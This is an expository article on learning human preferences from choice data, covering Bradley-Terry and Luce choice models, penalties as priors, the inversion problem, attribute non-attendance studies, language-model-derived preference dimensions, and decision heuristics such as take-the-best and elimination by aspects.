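# Using psychological priors to learn human preferences from choices

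## What a choice shows and why it leaves the reason open

Preference learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their choices. Economists use it to forecast demand, and shops, streaming services and social networks use it to decide what to show customers. It is also a standard step in building AI chatbots. A person reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes the method's appeal to the difficulty of writing by hand a formula for success at tasks such as helping in a household or driving through a busy city.

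Choice data are records of which option a person picked from a choice set, the two or more options shown together. Most data sets consist of pairs because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, people find it far easier to compare two things than to give either one a calibrated score. But each choice between two options records only which one the person picked, and the options usually differ in dozens of ways.

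A choice is the option a person is observed to pick. A preference is the unobserved value the person places on an option, also called latent utility. An option's attributes are the properties a person could name and weigh, such as price or clarity. Models use features, a broader category that includes any number describing an option, even one a person would not recognise.

### From picks to utilities

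The oldest way of linking choices to utilities treats choices as noisy. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option evokes a value in the chooser's mind that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person takes whichever option has the highest value at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, writes this value as a fixed number, the latent utility, plus a random disturbance. The disturbance explains why someone who likes coffee better than tea still orders tea on some mornings.

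Thurstone assumed that the disturbances follow the normal bell curve. A slightly different shape, the double exponential distribution, leads to a very simple formula. With u(a) and u(b) for the utilities of options a and b,

P(a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Pukdee and colleagues describe as the predominant approach to learning from comparisons today. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For a choice set S of any size the formula becomes

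P(a from S) = e^u(a) / (the sum of e^u(b) over every option b in S).

Economists call this version the multinomial logit, and neuroscientists call it the softmax function. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) uses the name of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived the formula in 1959 without describing any mental process. Luce started from a constraint on probabilities, his choice axiom, under which the chance of picking *a* from a large set must equal the chance of picking *a* from a smaller set inside it, times the chance that the pick from the large set falls in the smaller one. Adding an option therefore leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two existing options unchanged. Suppose a café customer orders coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%. The café adds hot chocolate, and she orders it on a quarter of her visits. Under the axiom, coffee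 drops to 45% and tea to 30%, so the ratio stays at three to two even if hot chocolate closely resembles one of them.

Real choosers break Luce's choice axiom, often in regular ways called context effects. According to Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a simple theory with many testable consequences and left out similarity and context on purpose. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that the axiom places no restriction on choices between pairs, because a set of two options contains no smaller set that offers a choice. Pairs can still be used to test the Bradley-Terry model. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the model predicts that a beats c 88% of the time, and a data set can contradict that. Even a data set that fits the prediction would not establish the mental process behind the choices. Yellott proved that other distributions of the disturbance give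 exactly the same predictions for pairs as the double exponential, and that choices among three options are needed to rule them out.

Fitting the model determines only differences in utility, so adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction. It determines the difference between two options only if a chain of overlapping choice sets connects them. If some people choose between a and b, and others choose among c, d and e, no amount of such data can show whether a has higher or lower utility than c. Pukdee and colleagues show that when people's choices do not follow the formula, fitting returns the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often it appears. Two researchers who show the same people different pairs can therefore estimate different utilities.

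### Twenty choices and 4,096 weights

A separate utility for every option is no help with an option that nobody has seen before. So the learner usually describes options by features, gives each feature a weight, and takes the weighted sum as the utility. In a pair, only the difference vector then matters, which is the list of one option's features minus the other's:

P(a over b) = σ(margin), where margin = the sum over all features k of weight_k × difference_k.

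*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would suppose that she liked the small classes and the liberal arts focus. Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, but nobody would suppose that was her reason. Alphabetical order is an incidental difference here, one that did not influence the choice but happens to go along with what did. In the difference vector, though, it is an entry just like class size, and nothing marks it as incidental.

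Real choice data can leave a model's weights largely undetermined. In the experiments of Wojtowicz and colleagues, each participant made 20 choices between films or between responses to a moral dilemma. A neural network described every option by an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a model of the person's preferences has 4,096 weights, one for each number. Twenty choices place at most 20 conditions on those weights, which can therefore change in at least 4,076 independent directions without altering the predicted probability of any choice the person made. In addition, for any pattern of picks, even the exact reverse of what the person chose, some set of weights fits perfectly. This holds as long as none of the 20 difference vectors (one option's embedding minus the other's) is a combination of the rest, which is nearly certain with so few vectors in so large a space.

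We can code three features so that Brown scores 1 higher than Penn State on each: smaller classes, more liberal arts, and an earlier place in the alphabet. The difference vector is then (1, 1, 1), and the only datum is that the student chose Brown. Weights of (3, 0, 0) give that choice a probability of 95%. So do weights of (1, 1, 1), and so do weights of (0, 0, 3), which describe a student who cares only about alphabetical order. Scaling up any of these weights always improves the fit, so the data alone can't determine a best set of weights.

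The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. The learner minimises

−log σ(margin) + ½ × the sum over k of penalty_k × weight_k².

Setting the slope to zero for each weight gives

weight_k = σ(−margin) × difference_k / penalty_k.

The factor σ(−margin) is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the rejected college, and it is the same for every feature. The relative sizes of the weights therefore depend only on how much the colleges differ on each feature and on that feature's penalty. If every penalty is 1, each weight must equal σ(−3 × weight), which gives about 0.29. If the penalty on alphabetical order is 100 instead, its weight falls to about 0.003 and the other two rise to about 0.34.

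Suppose the student now chooses between a new pair of colleges. One has smaller classes, matches the other on liberal arts, and comes later in the alphabet, so the difference vector is (1, 0, −1).

| Penalties (classes, liberal arts, alphabet) | Weights | Probability of Brown over Penn State | Probability of the small-class college in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 71% | 50% |
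| 1, 1, 100 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.003 | 66% | 58% |

The equal-penalty model fits the observed choice slightly better, but it gives each college 50% in the new pair because class size and the alphabet cancel exactly. Eight percentage points is a modest gain, as it should be after a single choice. But suppose the student makes 20 choices, and in all of them the three features differ together as they did between Brown and Penn State. The model with the heavy penalty now gives the small-class college about 79% in the new pair. The equal-penalty model still gives it 50%, and would after any number of such choices, because class size and the alphabet never favor different colleges in them.

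### A penalty is a prior

Giving every weight the same penalty builds in a specific assumption about preferences. If a weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/penalty, the negative logarithm of its density is ½ × penalty × weight², plus a constant. Minimising the penalised loss is therefore equivalent to finding the most probable weights with that Gaussian as the prior, the distribution describing what the learner considers likely before seeing any choices. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1, and a penalty of 100 to a standard deviation of 0.1. With equal penalties, the learner starts by assuming that a student is as likely to care strongly about the alphabet as about class size.

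That belief also depends on the units. If the data set records alphabetical order on a scale ten times finer, so that Brown and Penn State differ by 10 instead of 1, and every penalty stays at 1, the weights on classes and liberal arts shrink to about 0.03. The weight on the alphabet is about 0.33, and since it multiplies a difference of 10, alphabetical order contributes a hundred times as much to the margin as class size does. This model gives the student's actual choice a probability of 97%, the best fit of the three. In the new pair, it gives her a probability of about 4% of taking the small-class college. A scale ten times coarser has the opposite effect, exactly the same as that of a penalty of 100 on the original scale.

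With three hand-made features, a researcher can notice this and choose sensible units. In an embedding, the spread of the 4,096 numbers is a by-product of the network's training, so a uniform penalty on their weights amounts to a prior about people that no one has examined. Wojtowicz and colleagues remark that it is generally unclear how to place a prior over the weights of such a model, since a person cannot say how much anyone is likely to care about the 2,017th coordinate. Every learner has some prior, even if only through arbitrary scaling, and it remains open whether psychology can supply a better one.

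### The inversion problem

Even if a learner correctly credits a choice to the attribute that decided it, what moved the person may still differ from what the person wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself by watching what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has kept it in check by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that he always finishes the bags, so it orders larger ones, then more of them. It predicts his eating very well, but he now eats far more Doritos than he wants to and is ambivalent about keeping the pantry.

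The authors call a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure. They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander receives only the return times of sound pulses, and needs a physical model of how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity to convert them into distances. Similarly, an analyst needs a model of how mental states produce behaviour, and can run it backwards to infer the mental states. The need for a model is obvious with sonar but easier to miss with behaviour, because the reason for a click or a purchase seems plain.

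Expert judgement raises the same difficulty. A system that learns to read X-rays usually learns from what radiologists wrote down, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A model that predicts the written diagnosis perfectly will reproduce the errors radiologists make when tired, along with their expertise. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, the builders of such systems do not usually record how many hours the radiologist had worked.

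One objection to this approach is that it relies on preferences nobody can observe. Economics has a long tradition of studying behaviour itself, going back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues partly concede the objection. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they accept that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences. Their definition is also open to dispute because, as they note, a quick automatic response can be better than a deliberate one in familiar, predictable settings, so it is not obvious that the deliberate choice should always take precedence.

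Still, the distinction has observable consequences, and the clearest evidence in the paper comes from an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. The feed-ranking algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, the same users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. That comparison alone would be weak evidence, because people may not answer candidly on such a subject. But the researchers did not find the pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. Together these results fit an account in which users who scroll quickly make choices they would not endorse on reflection,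 and a ranking trained on those choices reproduces the bias in them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the puzzle of which difference drove a choice as one facet of the inversion problem, but more choice data can resolve only the puzzle. Enough varied pairs will eventually show whether class size or the alphabet drove the choices, while more records of empty Doritos bags will only improve the forecast that the next bag will be empty. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong proved in a 2018 paper, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases, so separating them requires information from outside the choices. Psychology offers plenty of candidates, but Kleinberg and colleagues complain that most of its findings give only the direction of an effect, for instance that people acting automatically rely more on stereotypes. An engineer correcting a ranking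 also needs to know the size of the effect.

### Four places where a prior can enter

The most direct way to build in an assumption about people is through the choice of features. Leaving alphabetical order out of the features is equivalent to making the penalty on it infinitely large. Removing it from an embedding is harder because it has no coordinate of its own. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead have a language model propose a handful of nameable attributes and restrict the learner to those.

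A prior can also concern the decision rule, the step from utilities to a choice. The Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum describes a chooser who weighs every feature of both options and is unaffected by what else is available. A student might instead rule out every college above a certain price and consider nothing else, or she might tick the first acceptable name on an alphabetical list. In the second case, alphabetical order influences her choice although she places no value on it. Deleting that feature would make matters worse, because the model would then attribute its influence to class size. The model should instead treat list order as part of how she chose, not as something she wants. Search engines offer a precedent, since people click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down, and once eye-tracking studies had measured this position bias, engineers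 could correct for it. Kleinberg and colleagues count that as a successful inversion, although it captures only a small part of what a searcher has in mind.

A Gaussian prior on the weights can also be centred on values other than zero. If earlier students mostly cared about class size, or if this one has said that she does, the learner can penalise weights for their distance from that expectation, and a few choices will then move them only slightly. A neural network that starts from pretrained weights and trains briefly on a person's choices behaves similarly, except that the expectation is in the network's parameters, where nobody can read it directly.

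Finally, the researcher decides what to ask. Twenty pairs in which the small college always comes first in the alphabet are less informative than two in which it does not. To pick those two, the researcher must already suspect which explanations are worth distinguishing. The researcher can also ask questions that don't involve choosing between options. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they are glad to have seen, using their answers to learn how clicks relate to satisfaction, and applying that relation to the millions of users who only click.

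## Choosing the attributes the model may use

A model can explain a choice only by differences that its features describe, so the first decision is which features to give it. Economists usually pick a handful of attributes by hand and invent options that differ only in those, in a survey called a discrete choice experiment. Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013), in *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, analyse one in which 571 Norwegian doctors read about a 50-year-old woman with a chronic condition and each made 12 choices between pairs of medicines. Each medicine was described only by five attributes: its total yearly cost, the share of patients who respond to it, what the patient pays, whether the patient prefers it, and the doctor's own experience with it. The simplest model of these data has seven weights, because some attributes have more than two levels,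 and there are 6,852 choices to fit them to, so there is little doubt about which weights fit best.

Hand-picking assumes that the researcher knows what matters, and that respondents read each attribute as the researcher meant it. The five medicine attributes came from interviews with doctors and medical researchers. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, surveyed 404 health workers about invented jobs. They took ten candidate attributes from earlier studies and used a qualitative study in Ethiopia to cut them to six. Respondents still seem to have misread one of the six, salary. The estimates imply that workers prefer a salary 20% below average to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that people skimmed the options and took "20%" for a raise. If so, no later analysis can recover what they think of pay.

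The method also depends on inventing the options. Nobody can reduce a film or a chatbot's answer to five attributes before showing it to people. If humour is left off the list, the jokes still influence people's choices, and the model will assign that influence to other attributes.

### When people ignore an attribute

A doctor who sees five attributes may look at only three. Choice economists call this attribute non-attendance, and model it by giving the attributes a person ignores a weight of exactly zero. With K attributes there are 2^K sets that a person might attend to, which makes 32 for the medicines and 64 for the jobs. Nobody observes which set a given doctor used, so Hole and colleagues sum over all of them:

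P(a doctor's choices) = the sum over every set C of [ P(C) × the product over the doctor's choices of P(choice | C) ].

P(choice | C) is the multinomial logit with the weights outside C set to zero. Hole and colleagues assume that doctors ignore each attribute independently of the others. If a_k is the probability of attending to attribute k, then P(C) is the product of a_k over the attributes in C, times the product of 1 − a_k over the rest. This takes five parameters, whereas estimating a separate probability for each of the 32 sets would take 31. Independence is a simplification, since a doctor who ignores one kind of cost might well ignore the other.

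*It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) examines a more serious flaw in the basic version of this model, which gives everyone who attends to an attribute the same weight. Suppose the shared weight on cost is 2 and one person's true weight is 0.3. The model can only assign her 2 or 0, and 0 is closer, so it treats her weak preference as no preference. The paper cites earlier studies estimating that 61% and even 90% of respondents ignored cost, which, taken literally, means that those people would pay any price for the smallest improvement.

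Their remedy is to let the weight vary continuously from person to person, while keeping a separate probability that it is exactly zero. This model fitted better in all three data sets they tried, and it substantially reduced the estimated rate of non-attendance, in some cases to zero. After the doctors had made their choices, Hole and colleagues asked them which attributes they had ignored. They also fitted both versions of the model to those choices.

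| Attribute | Doctors who said they ignored it | Inferred, one weight for all who attend | Inferred, weights vary between doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 23% | 37% | 8% |
| Effectiveness | 9% | 22% | 8% |
| Cost to the patient | 25% | under 1% | 0% |
| Patient's preference | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| Doctor's experience | 26% | 27% | 3% |

The drop was larger in Ethiopia. Among 202 community health workers, the one-weight model implied that all of them ignored salary and 72% ignored the job's effect on local health. When Arora and colleagues let the weights vary, the estimates fell to zero for every attribute except workload, which 68% still appeared to ignore. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018), which allowed up to 2,048 classes of traveller, likewise found non-attendance for only one attribute, waiting time, which about 23% appeared to ignore. Even that figure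 depends on the model's rule that nobody can enjoy waiting.

People clearly differ in what they care about, but it is much less certain that many of them ignore attributes outright. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures fit with a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower values are better. For the doctors, letting weights vary improved the BIC by 583 points over the plain logit, and adding non-attendance improved it by only 5 more. For the Ethiopian midwives, administrators and similar staff, the model with no non-attendance had the best BIC, although the fuller model did better on a criterion with a smaller penalty for parameters.

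Asking people which attributes they ignored can also be unreliable. *Evaluating producer preferences and information processing strategies for drought risk management tools*, a study of rice farmers in Bangladesh, cites earlier work that found little agreement between the attributes people said they ignored and those their choices suggested they ignored. A quarter of the Norwegian doctors said they had ignored the cost to the patient, yet almost none chose as if they had. Hole and colleagues suggest that these doctors wanted to signal that such costs were not their main concern.

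The doctors' answers were still informative. Hole and colleagues let each answer shift the estimated probability that the doctor ignored an attribute, which improved the BIC by another 100 points, twenty times the improvement from inferring non-attendance alone. For doctors who said they had ignored total cost, the estimated probability that they had done so was 50%, against 3% for the others. For the patient's preference, the figures were 79% and 13%. A learner that set the weight to zero whenever someone claimed to ignore an attribute would therefore be wrong about half the time on total cost, while one that discarded the claims would lose a lot of information. A soft prior suits this kind of evidence because it lowers the expected weight but lets choices override it.

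Most of this made little difference to the doctors' final valuations. The largest gap was in the value placed on the patient's preference. The plain logit implied that doctors would accept about 36,000 kroner a year in extra total cost to give a patient the medicine she preferred, while the model with both varying weights and non-attendance implied 56,000. Hole and colleagues suspect that doctors, who choose between medicines at work, ignore fewer attributes than most respondents do.

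### Assuming that most weights are zero

The model with varying weights and exact zeros amounts to a prior on each weight, with a lump of probability at zero and the rest spread out. Summing over every set of attributes is feasible with six attributes but not with 4,096 features. An ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, also produces zeros and takes less computation. A squared penalty barely increases when a weight moves slightly away from zero, so nearly every feature ends up with a small nonzero weight. An ℓ1 penalty increases as much for the first step away from zero as for any later step of the same size, so a feature keeps a weight of exactly zero if it improves the fit by less than that increase.

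Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, calculate how much the estimation error can shrink when only a few features matter. With d features and n comparisons, the error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to d/n. If only k of the weights are nonzero, the rate becomes (k/n) × log(d/k). With 4,096 features of which ten matter, the number multiplying 1/n falls from 4,096 to about 60, which is 68 times smaller. The rates leave out constants, so 60 comparisons may not be enough. Yao and colleagues show that the ℓ1 penalty comes close to the better rate. They also report that methods that exploit sparsity needed fewer comparisons and predicted better on synthetic data and on comparisons of language-model outputs.

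The benefit of pushing most weights to zero depends on which features the weights belong to. A taste for comedy is a single weight in a list of attributes, but in an embedding it is a direction that can run through most of the 4,096 coordinates. A viewer who cares only about comedy would then have thousands of non-zero weights, and pushing most of them to zero would misrepresent her taste.

Sparsity also doesn't help when two attributes always go together, because a sparse prior assumes that few attributes matter without specifying which. The student who chose Brown over Penn State had a difference of 1 on each of class size, liberal arts and alphabetical order. With an ℓ1 penalty of 0.25 on each weight, the best fit has weights that add up to 1.10, and any split of that total among the three features is equally good. Putting it all on class size gives the small-class college a 75% chance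 in the new pair, where the other college comes first in the alphabet. Putting it all on alphabetical order gives it 25%. This is why the guarantee that Yao and colleagues prove for the ℓ1 penalty requires conditions on how the features vary together across pairs.

### Keeping the directions in which options differ most

Principal component analysis is another way to shorten an embedding. It finds the direction along which the options vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A researcher keeps the first K of these directions, called components, and drops the rest. No other set of K directions captures more of the variance.

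The method assumes that people care about the things in which options differ most. If half of a set of chatbot answers contain tables, formatting could be a leading component even if no reader cares about it, while a wrong digit that ruins an answer barely moves its embedding. The method cannot correct for this because it uses neither choices nor any knowledge of people. It does adapt to the options at hand, unlike a random projection, which keeps K directions drawn at random. Researchers use random projections mainly as a baseline, to separate the benefit of having fewer weights from the benefit of having the right ones.

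### Attributes proposed by a language model

Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that language models usually give sensible reasons when asked in plain text why someone might have made a choice. A model trained on enough human writing evidently contains something like a prior about what people care about, but applying it to the weights on an embedding is difficult. Their method, weights to words, does this in five stages and produces a basis, a small set of named directions in the embedding.

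The first stage samples pairs. For films, the researchers drew 100 pairs from a collection of 100 films, using three bands of embedding distance so that some pairs were close and others far apart. In the second stage, the language model Qwen3-32B wrote five reasons why someone might choose each film in a pair, 1,000 in all. The researchers prompted it for short, general tastes that would apply to many films. They told it not to name the films or mention judgements of quality such as better acting.

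In the third stage, the same language model grouped the reasons into about 50 themes and turned the themes into named dimensions, each a quality that a film can have more or less of. The researchers then kept only the ten dimensions along which the films' embeddings varied most, so this method also relies partly on variance. The ten for films include emotional depth, humour, suspense and visual spectacle. Those for moral dilemmas include moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and financial prudence.

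In the fourth stage, the language model scored the options. It compared two films at a time on one dimension, with about 30 comparisons per film, and judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers threw out verdicts that changed with the order. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining verdicts for each dimension, which estimated each film's amount of humour, for example, instead of its utility.

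The fifth stage finds a direction in the embedding for each dimension. With φ(a) for the embedding of option a, the direction for dimension k is the vector v_k that minimises

the sum over options a of (score_k(a) − v_k · φ(a))² + α_k × ‖v_k‖²,

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v, and α_k sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then rescale each direction to length 1. A collection of 100 films leaves most of the 4,096 entries of v_k undetermined, so the penalty decides a great deal here too. As a check, Wojtowicz and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of the lowest-scoring options from that of the highest-scoring ones and compared the result with v_k. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, agreement ran from 0.72 to 0.83 for dilemmas and from 0.56 to 0.70 for films. The film directions are therefore the less secure of the two sets.

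Multiplying a difference vector by the ten directions gives ten numbers, which are the only information the learner keeps about the two options. It then has to estimate ten weights instead of 4,096 from a person's 20 choices.

### Adding the person's own corrections

Because each dimension has a name, the person can also correct the model. After each choice, the software takes the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and shows what it would infer, for example "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version of the experiment, participants could affirm or remove each statement, and in another they could adjust it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from preferring to skip something to loving it.

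The learner averages these responses into a vector of expected weights, m, with one entry per dimension. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

−(the sum over choices t of log σ(u_t · w)) + ½ × λ × ‖w‖² + ½ × μ × ‖w − m‖².

The vector u_t holds ten numbers for choice t, each the chosen option's value minus the rejected option's. The first two terms are the same as for the student's choice of college, with the same squared (ridge) penalty of strength λ on every weight. The third term is a Gaussian prior of strength μ centred on the person's feedback, and setting μ to zero removes the feedback's effect.

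The two penalties add up to a single Gaussian prior with penalty λ + μ, centred on m × μ / (λ + μ). The dilemmas experiment used λ = 0.01 and μ = 2, so the software started each participant's weights at 99.5% of the values implied by the feedback and held them there fairly firmly. When the researchers later searched for the settings that predicted best, the best μ for dilemmas was nearly always between 0.01 and 1, which means relying less on the feedback than the software had during the experiment.

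This is partly because the software derives each proposed statement from the choice the person has just made, so affirming every statement gives the learner the same evidence twice. Only removals and edits add new information. The researchers also scale m to the length of the weights fitted to the choices alone, so feedback can change the balance between dimensions in the prior but cannot express how strongly the person feels overall.

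### Two experiments with 20 choices each

Wojtowicz and colleagues pre-registered two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices, answering either "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" or "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" About a third of participants gave no feedback beyond their choices, and for this group the researchers compared the basis to a random projection onto ten directions. The other two groups each gave one of the two forms of feedback, and for them the researchers compared the basis with and without feedback.

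Accuracy is how often the learner correctly predicts one of a person's choices after fitting the other 19, with each choice held out in turn. The main analysis sets λ and μ using four fifths of the participants and measures accuracy on the other fifth. The table gives the resulting accuracy gains in percentage points, next to the gains at the settings the software used during the experiment.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, as run | Films, tuned | Films, as run |
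|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis against random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Affirm-or-remove feedback against basis alone | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Five-level feedback against basis alone | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The gain over random directions is clear in every column, but the gain from feedback is less consistent. With tuned settings, feedback helped in three of the four cases; the exception was affirming or removing statements about films, which had no measurable effect. With the settings actually used in the experiment, only the 1.8-point gain on dilemmas is distinguishable from zero. Feedback helped early, when the learner had seen few choices, and the benefit faded as it saw more. The best settings also differed between the two domains, so Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method in a new domain.

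Participants still favoured summaries of their preferences from the model with feedback over those from the model without it in all four cases. On a six-point scale centred on zero, the average rating for dilemmas was +0.47 with affirm-or-remove feedback and +0.64 with five-level feedback. For films, the averages were +1.07 and +1.37. Approval was strongest for films, even though the models that wrote those summaries predicted choices almost no better than the models without feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that tastes in films are easier to put into words. Another possibility is that people recognised statements they had approved minutes earlier. In either case, a person's endorsement of a preference profile is poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

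### A weak baseline and a missing one

Ten random directions are much easier to beat than ordinary preference learning, but Wojtowicz and colleagues present the gain over them as an improvement over ordinary preference learning. In their simulations, artificial participants chose according to known weights on the basis, so their preferences lay entirely within it. The basis still predicted only 56% to 65% of held-out choices, compared with 52% to 57% for the random directions and 50% for guessing. Each experiment also used one random draw of directions for all participants, so the reported uncertainty does not include variation between draws.

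The paper also includes a fairer test, which compares the language model's basis with principal components, using the same fitting procedure and number of directions. The language model's basis predicted better on dilemmas and about equally well on films, and both clearly beat the random projection. Principal components use no information about people, so the language model's ideas about what viewers want gave no clear advantage on films. The advantage on dilemmas is better evidence that those ideas carry information about preferences, but it comes from a single domain.

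Neither the paper nor its appendices compare the ten named directions with a ridge-penalised model on all 4,096 features, which is the comparison that would matter most to a practitioner. Such a model takes little compute to fit, because under a uniform squared penalty the best weights are always a combination of the 20 difference vectors, leaving only 20 unknowns. It is also likely to be a stronger baseline than random directions. As with the alphabet on its finer scale, the penalty has the least effect along the directions in which options differ most, so the model behaves roughly like principal components with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one after the tenth. Without this comparison, we don't know whether restricting the learner to ten named directions improves prediction or only matches it while producing weights that a person can read and correct, which would still be useful.

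### Signs of a bad basis

The method's weakest results are for answers written by language models, the options that reward models have to score. The researchers built a basis of 15 dimensions from 50 such answers and evaluated it only offline, without testing it on participants' choices. It captured 6% of the variance between answers, compared with about 15% to 17% in the other domains and roughly 43% for the best possible 15 directions. Fifty embeddings can differ in at most 49 independent directions, and 15 directions drawn at random from among those would capture about 31% of the variance on average. The named dimensions mostly describe ways in which these answers hardly differ.

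Low coverage is only a warning, because what people care about may be a small part of how options differ. On dilemmas, the basis captured only 58% as much variance as principal components but still predicted better. Coverage therefore can't show whether an attribute is missing. The film embeddings include the director and leading actors, but none of the ten film dimensions covers them. The prompt's ban on quality judgements also makes it hard for "a better film" to emerge as a reason. If a viewer chooses films because they star a particular comic actor, the model will infer that she loves humour. The error would show up when she turned down a comedy without him. A researcher can look for such gaps by checking whether a model that uses the whole embedding correctly predicts held-out choices that the basis gets wrong.

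Redundant dimensions are easier to detect. Wojtowicz and colleagues compute the share of each dimension's variance that the other dimensions don't explain. This share ranged from 74% to 99% for films. For language-model answers it averaged 54%, and it was 38% for practicality, as expected in a list that also contains actionability and efficiency. Such overlap does limited harm to predictions, but it distorts the summary. A ridge penalty spreads weight across the overlapping dimensions, so one strong preference appears as several weak ones.

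Bias in the labelling model is the hardest fault to detect with the method itself. One language model supplied the reasons, named the dimensions and scored the options, so a mistaken idea of what counts as social harmony could affect all three steps without any of them exposing it. Reversing the order of each pair catches inconsistent verdicts but not consistent bias. The dimension names can also be loaded. The low end of moral integrity covers actions that compromise a person's ethics for convenience or gain, so few participants are likely to strike out a statement that they value integrity, whatever they chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit such biases, but they did not check the dimensions against an independent list. A direct test would be to ask a sample of people to score the same options on the same dimensions.

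## Modelling the shortcuts people use to decide

Even with the right list of attributes, a learner has to assume something about how people combine them. In the usual weighted sum, every attribute counts, and a big enough lead on one can make up for a deficit on another. People often use simpler rules. They may compare options on one attribute alone, or count the points in an option's favour without considering how large each one is. Psychologists call a rule that ignores part of the information in this way a decision heuristic. If a person used a heuristic but the learner assumes a weighted sum, fitting will still produce weights, but they may predict badly for options unlike those in the data.

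### Five ways to do less work

Suppose someone has to decide which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Patient A has no dependents, would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has waited five years for it. Patient B has two dependents, would gain 15 years and has waited four.

A person who uses *tallying* counts the attributes on which each patient is ahead. Patient A wins two to one, and would still win if B had six dependents. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) illustrates the rule with a football match. The tallier backs the team that leads on more statistics, regardless of how large each lead is or how well each statistic predicts results.

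*Take-the-best* relies on a single attribute. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced it for questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. If they know both, they recall the cue they consider most reliable, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city does, they choose it and stop. Otherwise they try the next cue, and if no cue separates the cities, they guess. The cues are ordered by how often each one gives the right answer. A preference has no right answer, so a model of preferences has to rank attributes by their importance to the person. Someone who ranks dependents first gives the kidney to B without considering the other attributes.

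A *threshold* turns a quantity into a pass or a fail. Someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents treats two dependents the same as six, and someone who gives credit only for waits of more than six years treats A and B as equal on waiting. Gigerenzer and Goldstein built on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which applies a threshold to whole options. The chooser takes the first option that meets an aspiration level.

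*Ignoring* an attribute goes further, because the person treats all its values as the same. Models of attribute non-attendance represent this with a weight of zero. These models hardly improved the fit for the Norwegian doctors once weights could vary from one doctor to the next.

Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects* in 1972 for choice sets of any size. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) quote his definition, in which each option is a set of aspects. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, rules out every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Suppose a student gives a weight of 3 to small classes, 2 to being near home and 1 to low fees. College X has small classes and low fees, Y has small classes and is near home, and Z is near home and has low fees. Half the time she starts with small classes, which rules out Z. Only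 fees and distance can then separate X from Y, so she chooses Y two times in three. Over all three starting points, she chooses Y 58% of the time, X 27% and Z 15%.

As Kohli and Jedidi point out, this theory does not assume that people maximise utility. It also predicts that if one college has everything its rival has, plus free parking, the student will always choose it, because no aspect can rule it out. Under a Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 0.1 on parking, she would choose it only 52% of the time.

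### Edit each attribute, then add up

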